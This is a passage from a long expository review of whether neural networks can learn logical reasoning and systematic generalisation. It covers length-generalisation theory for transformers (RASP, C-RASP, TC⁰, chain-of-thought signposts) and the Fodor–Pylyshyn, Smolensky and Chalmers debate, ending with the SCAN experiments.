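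Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, wanted a network that could answer directly, without code or a written proof. They weakened the cues in a less demanding way, by making pairs of almost identical puzzles with opposite answers. To turn a true puzzle into a false one, for example, their program removes rules or facts until the proof fails, then adds others to compensate. In the combined data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.277 to 0.019.

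Researchers trained eight-layer transformers on Rule-Priority puzzles and tested them on Label-Priority ones. Training the network to write proofs as well as direct answers helped most, raising the accuracy of its direct answers by about 19 percentage points at the proof depths used in training. Adding paired puzzles to remove misleading cues raised accuracy by about 7 more points, but made no clear difference without the proofs, so the network also needed examples of the intermediate steps. With enough layers, direct answers became nearly as accurate as answers given after a written proof, but for proofs deeper than those in training, the network still had to write out its steps.

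A network can also sometimes learn intermediate steps that it is never shown. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer trained to follow a chain of links and rewarded only for its final answer. If a large enough share of the training puzzles need only a few steps, the network learns to move forward one link at a time, and the training time grows only polynomially with the length of the chain.

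SimpleLogic leaves out negation, which may be harder to learn. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), transformers trained on a limited set of formulas learned to use variables and connectives like "and" in new combinations, but didn't learn a general "not".

### RASP and longer inputs

Transformers generalise to inputs longer than any seen in training on some tasks but not others, an ability called length generalisation. One attempt to predict which tasks allow it uses RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do, such as computing something at every position at once or gathering information from other positions. Like a single pass through a transformer, a RASP program has no loop that runs longer for longer inputs.

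Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short program solves the task in RASP-L, a version of RASP limited to operations that transformers learn easily. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) summarises their experiments, in which transformers trained on short inputs could sort longer lists, find the most common item in them, and copy longer sequences without repeated items. The transformers failed on longer inputs when the task was addition or copying sequences with repeats, for which no RASP-L program was known.

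C-RASP is a more precisely defined relative, and most of the theorems use it. Its only way of moving information between positions is to count how many positions so far satisfy some condition. It can then add, subtract and compare the counts. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give an example that checks whether brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep:

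1. At every position, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets must be between 0 and 4.
2. At the last position, the two numbers must be equal.

For "(())" the difference goes 1, 2, 1, 0, so the program accepts it. For "())(" the difference goes 1, 0, −1, 0, so the program rejects it, even though it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A transformer can compute such counts, relative to the length of the text, by attending equally to every earlier position. The program doesn't depend on the length of the input, so the same program applies to ten brackets or ten thousand.

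A C-RASP program can decide majority, whether a string has more 1s than 0s, by comparing two counts. It cannot decide parity, whether the number of 1s is even. As a string of only 1s grows, the result of any fixed comparison of counts eventually stops changing, even if the comparison depends on the results of earlier ones. But the correct answer for parity changes with every added 1, so a program of fixed size will give wrong answers on long enough strings.

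Huang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. This learner sees every input up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then beyond some training length, the learner picks a transformer that also works on longer inputs. They also found that trained transformers generalised to longer inputs on some simple tasks but not others, broadly as C-RASP predicts, even though transformers can express all of them.

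Real training starts from random weights and changes them gradually, rather than searching for the simplest transformer. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) doubt that a task is easy to learn just because a short RASP program can solve it. They expect a large network with random weights to mix many computations chaotically at first. They haven't proved this, but they identify the main gap between the idealised learner and real training.

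When no suitable program exists, researchers can change the network or the task. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* trains a transformer to apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. For parity, addition and copying, the RASP-L program then only has to cover a single repetition, and the looped networks handled longer inputs better than ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues used their conjecture to find ways to make ordinary transformers do parity and addition on much longer inputs.

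### Chains of thought longer than those in training

A chain of thought also provides repetition, which can make a transformer Turing-complete if someone chooses the right weights. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) found that when chains become longer than those in training, a transformer can learn to solve only a much smaller class of problems, known as TC⁰.

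TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold units can solve with a fixed number of layers, provided the circuits grow only polynomially with the input. Parity is in TC⁰. Evaluating deeply nested formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" and tracking five objects through a long series of swaps are probably outside it, although nobody has proved this. A transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰, and researchers had thought that the main benefit of a chain was to solve problems outside it.

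The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The model writes its chain with a fixed, finite set of tokens.
- It uses a standard positional encoding or none at all.
- The learner is Huang and colleagues' idealised one, which here sees every correct chain up to a given length and must predict each next token.

This learner's success depends on whether a C-RASP program can produce each token of the chain from the text so far. Kraus and colleagues prove that if one can, a circuit of fixed depth can compute the final answer directly from the input, so the problem is in TC⁰ however long the chain is. For a problem outside TC⁰, they conclude that length generalisation fails for infinitely many training lengths, at least if the test inputs may be sufficiently longer than the training ones. This doesn't rule out success on inputs, say, twice as long.

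To simulate a Turing machine in a chain, the model has to find the current symbol in a tape cell. This is difficult because the chain may contain many entries about that cell, and only the latest one counts. Suppose cell 7 starts with 0. In one run, the machine writes 1, then 0, then 1. In another, it writes 1, then 1, then 0.

| Run | Values written | Count of values | Changes recorded | Count of changes | Current value |
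|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 1 | two 1s, one 0 | 0→1, 1→0, 0→1 | two up, one down | 1 |
| Second | 1, 1, 0 | two 1s, one 0 | 0→1, none, 1→0 | one up, one down | 0 |

Counting the values gives the same result for both runs, whereas counting the changes gives the right answer for each. Kraus and colleagues therefore have the chain record only changes. They also give each cell its own token, called a signpost, so the model can find all the entries about cell 7 by matching labels. With these two fixes, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, and the chain's length grows in proportion to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. This avoids the exponential padding in Jiang and colleagues' construction, which overcame the same limit with a special positional encoding.

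The number of signposts has to grow with the input, so this result drops the assumption of a finite set of tokens. A real model can read only a limited number of tokens, and would need at most half that many signposts. It must also have seen each signpost in training, or it would have the same problem Marcus's network had with the last digit. Kraus and colleagues start the numbering at a random point in every training example, so that even short examples use the higher-numbered signposts.

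They tested both remedies on transformers with 25 million parameters, training on inputs of length up to 30 and testing up to 60. For parity, their chain alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has one more token than the input has 1s. For the input 1101, the chain is "even, odd, even, odd" and the answer is "odd". A C-RASP program can do this by comparing counts, although no C-RASP program can solve parity without a chain. The trained network remained accurate up to twice the training length, whereas one with a more usual chain did not. When tracking five objects, networks with signposts remained accurate up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes extended this further. Signposts also helped with nested formulas. The reported results come from the three best of seven training runs for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, so a typical run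 would probably do worse.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the theorem. Understanding sentences such as "both true and it is not the case that false" requires evaluating a nested formula. If evaluating such formulas is outside TC⁰, Wei argues, a pure transformer cannot learn to interpret sentences of unlimited depth, and systems that do well have received the rules for combining meanings from their designers. The argument works only under Kraus and colleagues' assumptions. A transformer with signposts is still a neural network trained on examples, and by their second theorem, signposts allow the idealised learner to learn any computable task. However, someone must design the format of the chain, which is also a kind of help.

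### How long the training examples must be

The theorems show that the idealised learner succeeds beyond some training length, but they don't specify that length. Training length can matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which networks of any size from 50 million to 3 billion parameters, when trained to add 15-digit numbers, couldn't add 20-digit ones. Networks trained on 30-digit numbers, however, could add 60-digit ones.

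Suppose a learner knows that some C-RASP program of at most a given size solves the task. There are only finitely many such programs, and for any two that ever disagree, there is a shortest string on which they do. Once the learner has seen the correct answer for every string up to the length of the longest of these, only correct programs are left, so a sufficient length always exists. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate this length, or even an upper limit on it, from the size of the program. Such limits had seemed possible for one- and two-layer transformers under certain restrictions. The result already holds for C-RASP programs with two layers of counting.

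Their proof uses equations in whole numbers. For any such equation, they show how to write a C-RASP program that accepts some string if the equation has a solution and rejects every string if it doesn't. The counts of different letters in the string serve as the unknowns. If one could calculate a sufficient length, one could run the program on every string up to that length. If it rejected them all, it would reject all longer strings too, and the equation would have no solution. But mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide which of these equations have solutions, so no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length.

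This describes the worst case, and particular tasks can be much easier. For example, a learner can learn majority with one layer of counting from strings whose length is at most proportional to the square of the largest constant allowed in the program. The limit is also computable for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, as real ones do. Yang and colleagues show that it then grows exponentially with the size of the program, and that some tasks require an example that long. If the length doubled with each extra symbol, a program of 50 symbols could require strings of about 10¹⁵ characters.

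*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Writing repeated blocks in a short form, such as "a thousand a's" instead of a thousand letters, makes the required length polynomial for fixed-precision transformers. Some of the very long examples may therefore be long mainly because of repetition.

### Testing the theories on small transformers

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can do, including C-RASP and TC⁰, on the same 19 tasks. They classified each task as easy or hard under each theory, proving new results where necessary. All seven theories describe a single pass through the network, with no chain of thought.

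They then trained small transformers to see which predictions came true. In one experiment, they trained and tested on inputs of the same size. In another, they trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, using 27 combinations of network size and positional encoding with five runs each. A task counted as easy if at least one trained network scored above 90% at every size, after a correction for guessing.

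| Prediction | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 correct | 13 correct |
| TC⁰ | 10 correct | 8 correct |
| "Hard" for every task | 11 correct | 10 correct |

The last row follows from the number of tasks the networks failed and gives a baseline for judging the theories. C-RASP clearly improves on it. TC⁰ does worse than always predicting failure, which is understandable because it is an upper limit on what transformers can express, and training may not find a solution to a task within that limit.

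Three of C-RASP's predictions for longer inputs were wrong. One was that networks could learn to check brackets with limited nesting, using a program like the one above, but none of the trained networks did so at every test size. Another was that networks could not learn to find the previous occurrence of a symbol and report what came next, but they did with 5 of the 27 combinations. C-RASP can only count, while real attention can pick out positions by their content. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, as a result, some look-up tasks require a C-RASP program that grows exponentially with the length of the labels, while a single attention head needs to grow only in proportion to that length.

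C-RASP correctly predicted that the networks would learn majority and not parity, but it doesn't explain why they failed at parity. They failed even on eight-bit inputs, of which there are only 256. Even after training on 65,536 examples, they got no more than about 59% of those examples right. A transformer could store all 256 answers, so C-RASP's limit on long inputs can't be the reason.

Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin offered a better explanation in 2024. Flipping any one bit of the input changes its parity, but changes the majority only when the vote is nearly tied. Hahn and Rofin showed that a transformer can be this sensitive to every bit only if its weights are set so precisely that small changes to them ruin the result. Training has little to guide it towards such weights.

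The networks also failed to learn to tell whether a graph contains a given link, although this requires only finding one item in a list. They succeeded when training gave them feedback on every link in the graph instead of only on the final answer. As with the logic puzzles, the networks could represent the solution, and more detailed feedback helped training find it.

### Pretrained language models

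Large language models differ from these small networks in size, training data and training methods, so researchers have to test them separately. Kraus and colleagues tried their remedies, without further training, on three models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. Numbers in the prompt served as signposts, and five worked examples showed the models how to use them. This generally improved accuracy on nested formulas and on tracking five objects, especially for longer inputs. The models also reported the final values of variables in code more accurately when comments recorded each change, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0". The gains suggest that the format of a chain matters for large models too, but they don't show that these models have the theoretical limits of the idealised learner.

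Altabaa and colleagues gave five language models 17 of their tasks, with reasoning switched off to match the theories' assumption of a single pass. For inputs of size 128, the models succeeded on only two tasks: checking whether a list contains a given symbol and whether a graph contains a given link. C-RASP correctly predicted the results on 12 of the 17 tasks and TC⁰ on 4, whereas predicting failure every time would have been correct on 15. The language models failed at majority, which small transformers had learned easily, but succeeded at finding a link, which small transformers had not learned to do. The architecture alone can't explain these differences, and Altabaa and colleagues suggest that training data, training methods and the way text is split into tokens all play a part.

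With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, but not addition or the bracket tasks. Altabaa and colleagues think the unusual answer format probably caused the bracket failures. GPT-5's successes don't contradict the theorem about chains of thought, because the theorem concerns chains that become much longer than those in training, and GPT-5 may well have trained on longer chains than these tasks require.

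## Is a network that reasons only an implementation of a symbolic program?

Suppose training did lead a network to learn forward chaining, and the network then solved every logic puzzle correctly. One could take this as evidence that networks explain reasoning, or reply that the symbolic program explains it and the network is only the machinery that runs the program. Psychologists and philosophers argued over this in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly about the human mind, but the same issue arises for any network whose behaviour a program describes well.

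### Broadbent's objection

In 1985 James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a model of memory in which each memory is a pattern over many units and the same weights store many memories. The psychologist Donald Broadbent replied in *A question of levels* (1985) that memory probably does work this way, but that this is a fact about physiology. In Marr's terms, he placed the model at the implementation level and psychological theory at the computational level, so he thought psychological evidence had no bearing on the model.

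Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, answered that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level, where most psychological theories belong. The algorithm affects how long a task takes, which problems are hard and how performance suffers under noise. They offered their network as an account of the algorithm, and so as a rival to theories such as John Morton's, in which each word has its own detector, called a logogen.

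Broadbent had also argued that the two kinds of model are equivalent, because a distributed memory can't compute anything that a memory with a separate place for each item can't. Rumelhart and McClelland thought this kind of equivalence too weak to matter, and gave the example of sorting. One way to sort a list is to compare every pair of items, and another is to repeatedly merge short sorted lists into longer ones. Both methods produce the same list and neither is an implementation of the other, but for 1,000 names the first takes 499,500 comparisons and the second takes fewer than 10,000.

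Many of their colleagues preferred to compare Morton's theory to a program in Pascal and the network to the assembly code, the more detailed instructions that a compiler produces from that program. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that the two match exactly only because the compiler makes them match. Most possible assembly programs don't come from any Pascal program, and one that a programmer wrote directly in assembly code may have no exact counterpart in Pascal. The same may be true of the brain, since presumably no compiler produced it from a psychological theory.

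They thought Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory made a better comparison, and credited the idea to Paul Smolensky. The two theories agree about most everyday objects, and Newton's is easier to use, but quantum theory explains why Newton's fails where it does. Similarly, someone using Morton's theory has to decide whether a word has one detector or three. In the network, a detector is only a group of units that tend to act together, so there can be something like half a detector.

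Rumelhart and McClelland were right that equal computing power doesn't make one model an implementation of another. But their reply doesn't show that the physics comparison fits every network. If a network's states match a program's step for step, the comparison with Pascal fits better, and we can only tell whether they match by examining the network.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), gave a more general reason for treating networks as implementations. They call a model "Classical" if it builds complex representations out of simpler ones and its operations respond to how the parts fit together. For example, a Classical machine can write expressions on a tape and, whenever it finds one of the form "P and Q", write P, however long P and Q are. A network can draw the same inference using a node labelled "A and B" with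 a link to a node labelled "A". But the first node doesn't contain the second, and the network needs two more nodes and another link to get from "C and D" to "C". The labels have no effect on how the network runs.

A Classical machine must store the structured expressions its rules apply to, but it does not have to store the rules themselves, since an engineer can build them into the wiring. So showing that a network forms past tenses without a stored rule is not an argument against Classical models.

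Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument has six steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and this is not an accident.
2. Symbolic models explain this, because they build both thoughts from the same parts.
3. A network either has structured representations, with operations that respond to their structure, or it doesn't.
4. If it doesn't, it leaves systematicity unexplained, because one could just as easily wire a network that can represent only one of the two thoughts.
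5. If it does, it implements a symbolic model, and the symbolic model provides the explanation.
6. Networks are therefore either inadequate as theories of thought or no alternative to symbolic models.

An older argument relied on the claim that people could in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could reject that idealisation, since nobody understands more than a finite number. The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it needs only short sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare speaking a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could learn the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker is limited in this way. They call a mind with such gaps "punctate".

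They expect animals to be systematic too. They would find it very strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture where a square is larger than a triangle, but never the one where the triangle is larger. They admit that this is an empirical question, and say only that they would bet on the answer.

The network for the height problem has separate units for Ann as x and Ann as z, so it could learn to handle Ann in one position but not in the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same criticism of codes with separate features for John as the one who loves and John as the one who is loved.

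Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object to treating networks as implementations of symbolic programs. But biochemistry and quantum mechanics also describe processes that implement thought, and psychologists can usually ignore them. An ordinary computer is a network of elements that respond roughly like threshold units, but its programs don't look like networks. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) restates their conclusion that if networks only implement a symbolic model, the networks' internal states are irrelevant to psychological theory.

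### A language of four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain the argument with a language that has four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is Ann, b is Ben and R means "saw", the second sentence is "Ann saw Ben". A list of four entries can produce all of them, and is probably the simplest way to store such a small language. But the list doesn't explain why every speaker knows all four, because a list can hold any of the 2⁴ = 16 possible selections from them, counting the empty one. For example, deleting bRa leaves a list of three that works just as well.

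The rule that xRy is a sentence whenever x and y are names gives all four sentences when there are two names. If a speaker learns a third name, c, the rule gives five more at once: aRc, bRc, cRa, cRb and cRc. A list could gain these one at a time, in any order. So if speakers can always use a new name in every position as soon as they learn it, only the rule explains why.

A speaker with the complete list would pass any test on the four sentences, so Goodale and Mascarenhas insist that systematicity involves more than behaviour and also requires an account of why such minds always have all four. They allow that the brain might store a list, but think a symbolic analysis would still be needed to state the pattern and explain it. This seems only half right, because if the brain stores a list, the symbolic rule describes the pattern, but something else, such as how people acquire the list, must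 explain why it is always complete.

### Do symbolic models explain systematicity?

According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that symbolic models have the same problem, because building thoughts out of parts does not guarantee systematicity. A simple symbolic rule shows this: xRy is a sentence if x and y are names, unless x is b and y is a. The rule operates on structured expressions, so it is Classical by Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, but it gives only aRa, aRb and bRb.

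This matters because of the standard Fodor set for networks. He and Brian McLaughlin complained that connectionist theory is "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and nonsystematic networks. The same is true of symbolic theory if it requires only structured representations.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that symbolic systems are systematic by default. To create a gap, one has to add an exception, which makes the rule longer and needs its own justification. They also mention that Steven Phillips and William Wilson, dissatisfied with this reply, used category theory, a branch of mathematics, to identify the symbolic theories that must be systematic.

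The default is an advantage, but it comes from a preference for simple rules, not from symbols alone. In a language of four sentences, that preference should favor the list, as Goodale and Mascarenhas say. The rule becomes simpler than the list only as the language gains names, just as the rule about height stays one line long while its table grows.

If symbolic theories may assume simplicity, network theories may presumably make a similar assumption. For instance, an engineer could make a network use the same weights for a name in either position, as Marcus's critics did for the digits of a number. Such a network would treat a and b alike in both positions by default, and would need extra machinery to have a gap. Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably answer, as Marcus did, that this network implements a symbolic model. So the argument depends on whether every network with structured representations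 implements one.

### Rules as approximations

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, denied that a network that reasons is only an implementation of a symbolic program. In his account, the activity of a single unit represents a subsymbol, which is finer than a concept. A network has many subsymbols where a symbolic model has one symbol, and a single symbolic step, such as fetching an item from memory, becomes many small numerical operations. He calls this the subconceptual level and places it below the concepts people consciously use but above the details of nerve cells.

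At the subconceptual level, the network satisfies many soft constraints at once. A positive link between two units, for example, favours having both active, but other links can outweigh it. If we describe the network in terms of concepts, the result can look like the application of a hard rule. But the network doesn't use the rule, so its behaviour will sometimes depart from it. Smolensky therefore rejected the suggestion that networks might show how the brain implements Lisp, a programming language popular in artificial intelligence. He thought this missed the challenge networks posed to symbolic theories.

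The LSTMs that learned to compare rows of a's and b's are a much later example of this idea. If we describe one as a counter, we can correctly predict its answers for short rows. But we need the lower-level description, which includes its imperfect gates, to predict that it will drift and fail on long ones.

Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that approximate symbols could support valid reasoning. Smolensky had suggested that the representation of "coffee" differs between "can with coffee" and "man with coffee", with only a family resemblance between them. But consider this inference:

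- Turtles are slower than rabbits.
- Rabbits are slower than Ferraris.
- So turtles are slower than Ferraris.

This has the same form as the rule about height, and it depends on "slower than" meaning the same thing each time. It isn't enough for both relations to be transitive. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but we can't conclude that turtles are slower than Ferraris from the facts that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris.

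Their objection is reasonable against a theory that offers only "resemblance". However, a network can reach exact conclusions even if its activities vary slightly between occasions. A threshold unit gives the same output for a range of inputs, and the gaps in Siegelmann and Sontag's stack code serve the same purpose. Someone who holds Smolensky's view has to show that the approximation is good enough where people reason reliably and breaks down where their reasoning fails.

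Smolensky didn't claim to have shown this. He wrote that it was far from clear whether networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he also accepted that systematicity arises almost automatically in a symbolic model but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network, and he proposed tensor products as a way to achieve it.

### Structure without separate parts

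Chalmers (1990), in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, objects that their argument would rule out networks they accept as possible. Fodor and Pylyshyn begin with a network that has one unit for each thought, and show that its representations have no structure. They then say that nothing changes if each thought is a pattern over many units. Since every network uses one of these codes, it would follow that no network can have structured representations. But they agree that a network can implement a Turing machine, whose expressions do have structure. Chalmers argues that they can't simply exempt such networks, because their argument applies to every network.

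Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that their target is a theory that assigns meanings to nodes and recognises only causal links between them. In a network that simulates a Turing machine, the expressions on the simulated tape also have meanings, and those expressions have parts. Chalmers is right, though, that this leaves a gap. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a pattern over many units can lack meaningful parts, but they would need to show that it must lack them unless the network implements a symbolic program.

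The philosopher Tim van Gelder described a possibility that fits into this gap. A written expression such as aRb contains the letter a. Other codes don't contain the parts of what they represent, but a reliable procedure can recover those parts. Numbers provide a simple example. Let one factor of 2 mean that a comes first and two factors of 2 mean that b comes first, and let factors of 3 do the same for the second position:

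| Sentence | Code | Code doubled | Sentence after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| aRa | 2 × 3 = 6 | 12 | bRa |
| aRb | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 | 36 | bRb |
| bRa | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 | 24 | none |
| bRb | 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 | 72 | none |

Factorising 18 shows that a comes first and b second, although neither letter is written in the number. The first two rows also show an operation that respects this structure without factorising the number. Doubling changes a to b in the first position, whatever the second name is.

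Chalmers tested whether a network could learn operations of this kind. Fodor and McLaughlin had argued that an operation can respond to structure only if the representation contains explicit tokens of the parts. Chalmers trained a network to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". The subject, verb and object could each be one of five words, which gave 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sentences of each type.

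He first trained an encoder of a type that Jordan Pollack had invented. Each word has a code of 13 units. The encoder compresses three words, 39 units in all, into 13 units and is trained to reproduce the original 39 from them. The 13 middle units serve as a code for all three words. Because this code is the same size as the code for one word, the encoder can use it as an input again, and every sentence ends up as 13 numbers. For the passive sentence, it compresses "is love" and "by John" separately, filling the empty places with a blank, then combines the two results with "Michael".

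A second network received the 13 numbers for an active sentence and had to produce the 13 numbers for its passive counterpart.

| Stage | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding | All 250 sentences | The decoder recovered every sentence |
| Active to passive | 75 pairs | All 50 held-out sentences correct |
| Passive to active | 75 pairs | All held-out sentences correct |

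The second network can't have been guessing, since each question had 125 possible answers. But the test was easier than it may seem, because the encoder had already learned all 250 sentences, including the ones held back from the second network. Each word also appeared in each position in about 15 of the 75 active training sentences. The second network therefore had to handle new combinations of words, but never a name in a new position, which is the case where Marcus's networks failed.

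Chalmers concluded that networks can process structure without extracting the parts. A symbolic procedure would have to extract them, so in his view such networks don't implement one. He showed that a network can compute the passive sentence without running the decoder first. But the second network has its own middle layer, and one would have to examine that layer's activities, not just the scores, to find out whether it separates the words again.

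Even if it doesn't separate them, the experiment addresses only part of the argument. It is evidence against the claim that every network that handles structure implements a symbolic model, but it doesn't explain why minds are systematic, because Chalmers could have trained the same network on an incomplete set of sentences, such as one in which Michael never loves anyone.

### What "mere" implementation requires

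Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accept that networks are theories of implementation but deny that this makes them irrelevant to psychology. They distinguish two meanings of "independent of its implementation". The first is that one can specify a program without mentioning the hardware, which is often true. The second is that the hardware never affects what happens at the level of the program, which everyone agrees is absurd, since hardware affects speed, reliability and the effects of damage. But dismissing implementation as irrelevant seems to require something close to the second claim.

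Their simplest example is a procedure that adds two numbers by taking 1 from the second and adding 1 to the first until the second is 0. It needs a million rounds to add a million to a million. Most people know the answer in less than a second, and nerve cells are so slow that researchers estimated a limit of about 100 steps in that time. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the firing of nerve cells may not be the relevant kind of step. But even if the limit is 100 times higher, the procedure is still 100 times too slow. Facts about the hardware can therefore rule out a theory about the algorithm, although they don't determine which algorithm is correct.

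Chater and Oaksford's other main example concerns everyday conclusions that have exceptions. If Fred walks past the window at nine o'clock, he is on his way to buy a newspaper, unless it is Christmas Day, or someone is mugging him, or he is already reading *The Times*. A symbolic program must represent all the exceptions and check that none applies, and this kind of checking is NP-hard in general. Grouping the exceptions doesn't help much, because each rule needs its own groups. For example, a road accident might distract Fred from buying a newspaper but not from going to work.

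A network represents similar things with similar patterns of activity. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the same weight changes make it more likely to conclude that gorillas like them too. It can also store the fact that gorillas don't like onions, which then overrides the default conclusion. Chater and Oaksford see this as a case where the implementation does a difficult task that the program would otherwise have to do, though they call it a toy example.

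The gorilla example seems to be a better argument against calling the network an implementation at all. If the original program has no rule about gorillas and the network reaches a conclusion about them, the two give different answers. A symbolic program could reach the same conclusion by comparing lists of features, but that would be a different program. The addition example doesn't have this problem, because the hardware limits which procedure people could be using but doesn't change the answers that procedure gives.

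To be only an implementation of a program, a network must be strongly equivalent to it throughout the range of inputs in question, and nothing else about the network may affect the answers. Siegelmann and Sontag's network meets this standard if its arithmetic is exact. The LSTM counter doesn't meet it if rows can be any length, and the 1986 past-tense network doesn't meet it for the rule "add -ed".

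The answer also depends on how much of the mind the symbolic program covers. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that networks might explain some mental processes, such as statistical inference, but doubted that there were many. Chalmers imagines two behaviourists telling the first cognitive psychologists that any theory that accounts for conditioning merely implements behaviourism. The behaviourists would be wrong, because a theory of the mind has to explain more than conditioning. Similarly, a network could implement a symbolic account of sentence structure and still offer a different account of perception, memory or movement.

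Knowing what networks in general can compute doesn't settle whether a network that reasons is only implementing a symbolic program. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) points out that a brain without external storage is equivalent to a very large finite automaton. This limits the possible architectures but doesn't determine the format of the brain's representations. The paper also warns against inferring internal structure from behaviour and successful models alone.

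Even when a network does implement a symbolic program, the details of the implementation can change the predictions. *Marr's Three Levels* gives classical genetics as an example of a theory that doesn't depend on its implementation, because it predicts how traits will be distributed among offspring without reference to DNA. But Mendel's rule that different traits are inherited independently fails for genes that lie close together on the same chromosome, and the physical arrangement of the genes explains why. Similarly, SHRUTI's limit on how many individuals it can track comes from the timing of its pulses, and no one would predict that limit from its rules alone.

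Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept all this, but they would assign such effects to the theory of the implementation. They describe behaviour as the joint result of symbol manipulation and the medium that carries it out, and they attribute much of its noise and variability to the medium. That division is hard to maintain alongside Pylyshyn's own method, which uses response times and errors to find out which procedure people follow. A psychologist who sees people lose track after seven individuals needs a theory of both the procedure and the hardware to tell which is responsible.

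## Have trained networks become systematic?

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks don't explain why anyone who understands one sentence also understands others made of the same parts. It is easier to test whether a trained network at least behaves this way. By 2017 recurrent networks were the best machine translators, so they could handle sentences they had never seen. It was less clear whether they did so by recombining words according to rules.

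### "Jump" and "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested such networks on SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, such as LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
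| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

The task has only 13 words and 6 actions, and every command has exactly one translation, so a short program could translate them all. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs, trained each five times, and varied which commands they held back for the test.

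| Commands held back | Accuracy of the best design |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that require more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

On the random test, even a network that had seen only 4% of the commands, or about 840, got roughly 93% of the others right. But with "jump" held back, the networks failed almost completely. They had seen "jump" by itself many times, as well as "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice", yet they couldn't work out "jump twice".

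"Turn left" was easier because its action also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP never occurred in a longer sequence during training. Even the networks that did well on "turn left" made odd mistakes. One translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong, which is the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said people don't have.

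Nothing in the training examples shows that "jump" can combine with "twice", and a language could have a verb that only occurs alone. Lake and Baroni accepted that this might make the "jump" test too demanding, so they added some longer commands with "jump" to the training set. With 8 of them, the best network got 38.3% of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network evidently could learn to use the word, but only gradually, whereas someone who knows that "x twice" means doing x and then x again wouldn't need the added commands. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation, so a high score wouldn't prove much either.

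Lake and Baroni found the same weakness in a small translation experiment. They added the sentence "I am daxy" and its French translation to a network's training data 1,000 times. They then tested the network on eight new phrases, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which it had seen in 80 different phrases.

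### Practising on invented languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They used a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights and changed its training tasks. Their method is a kind of meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones.

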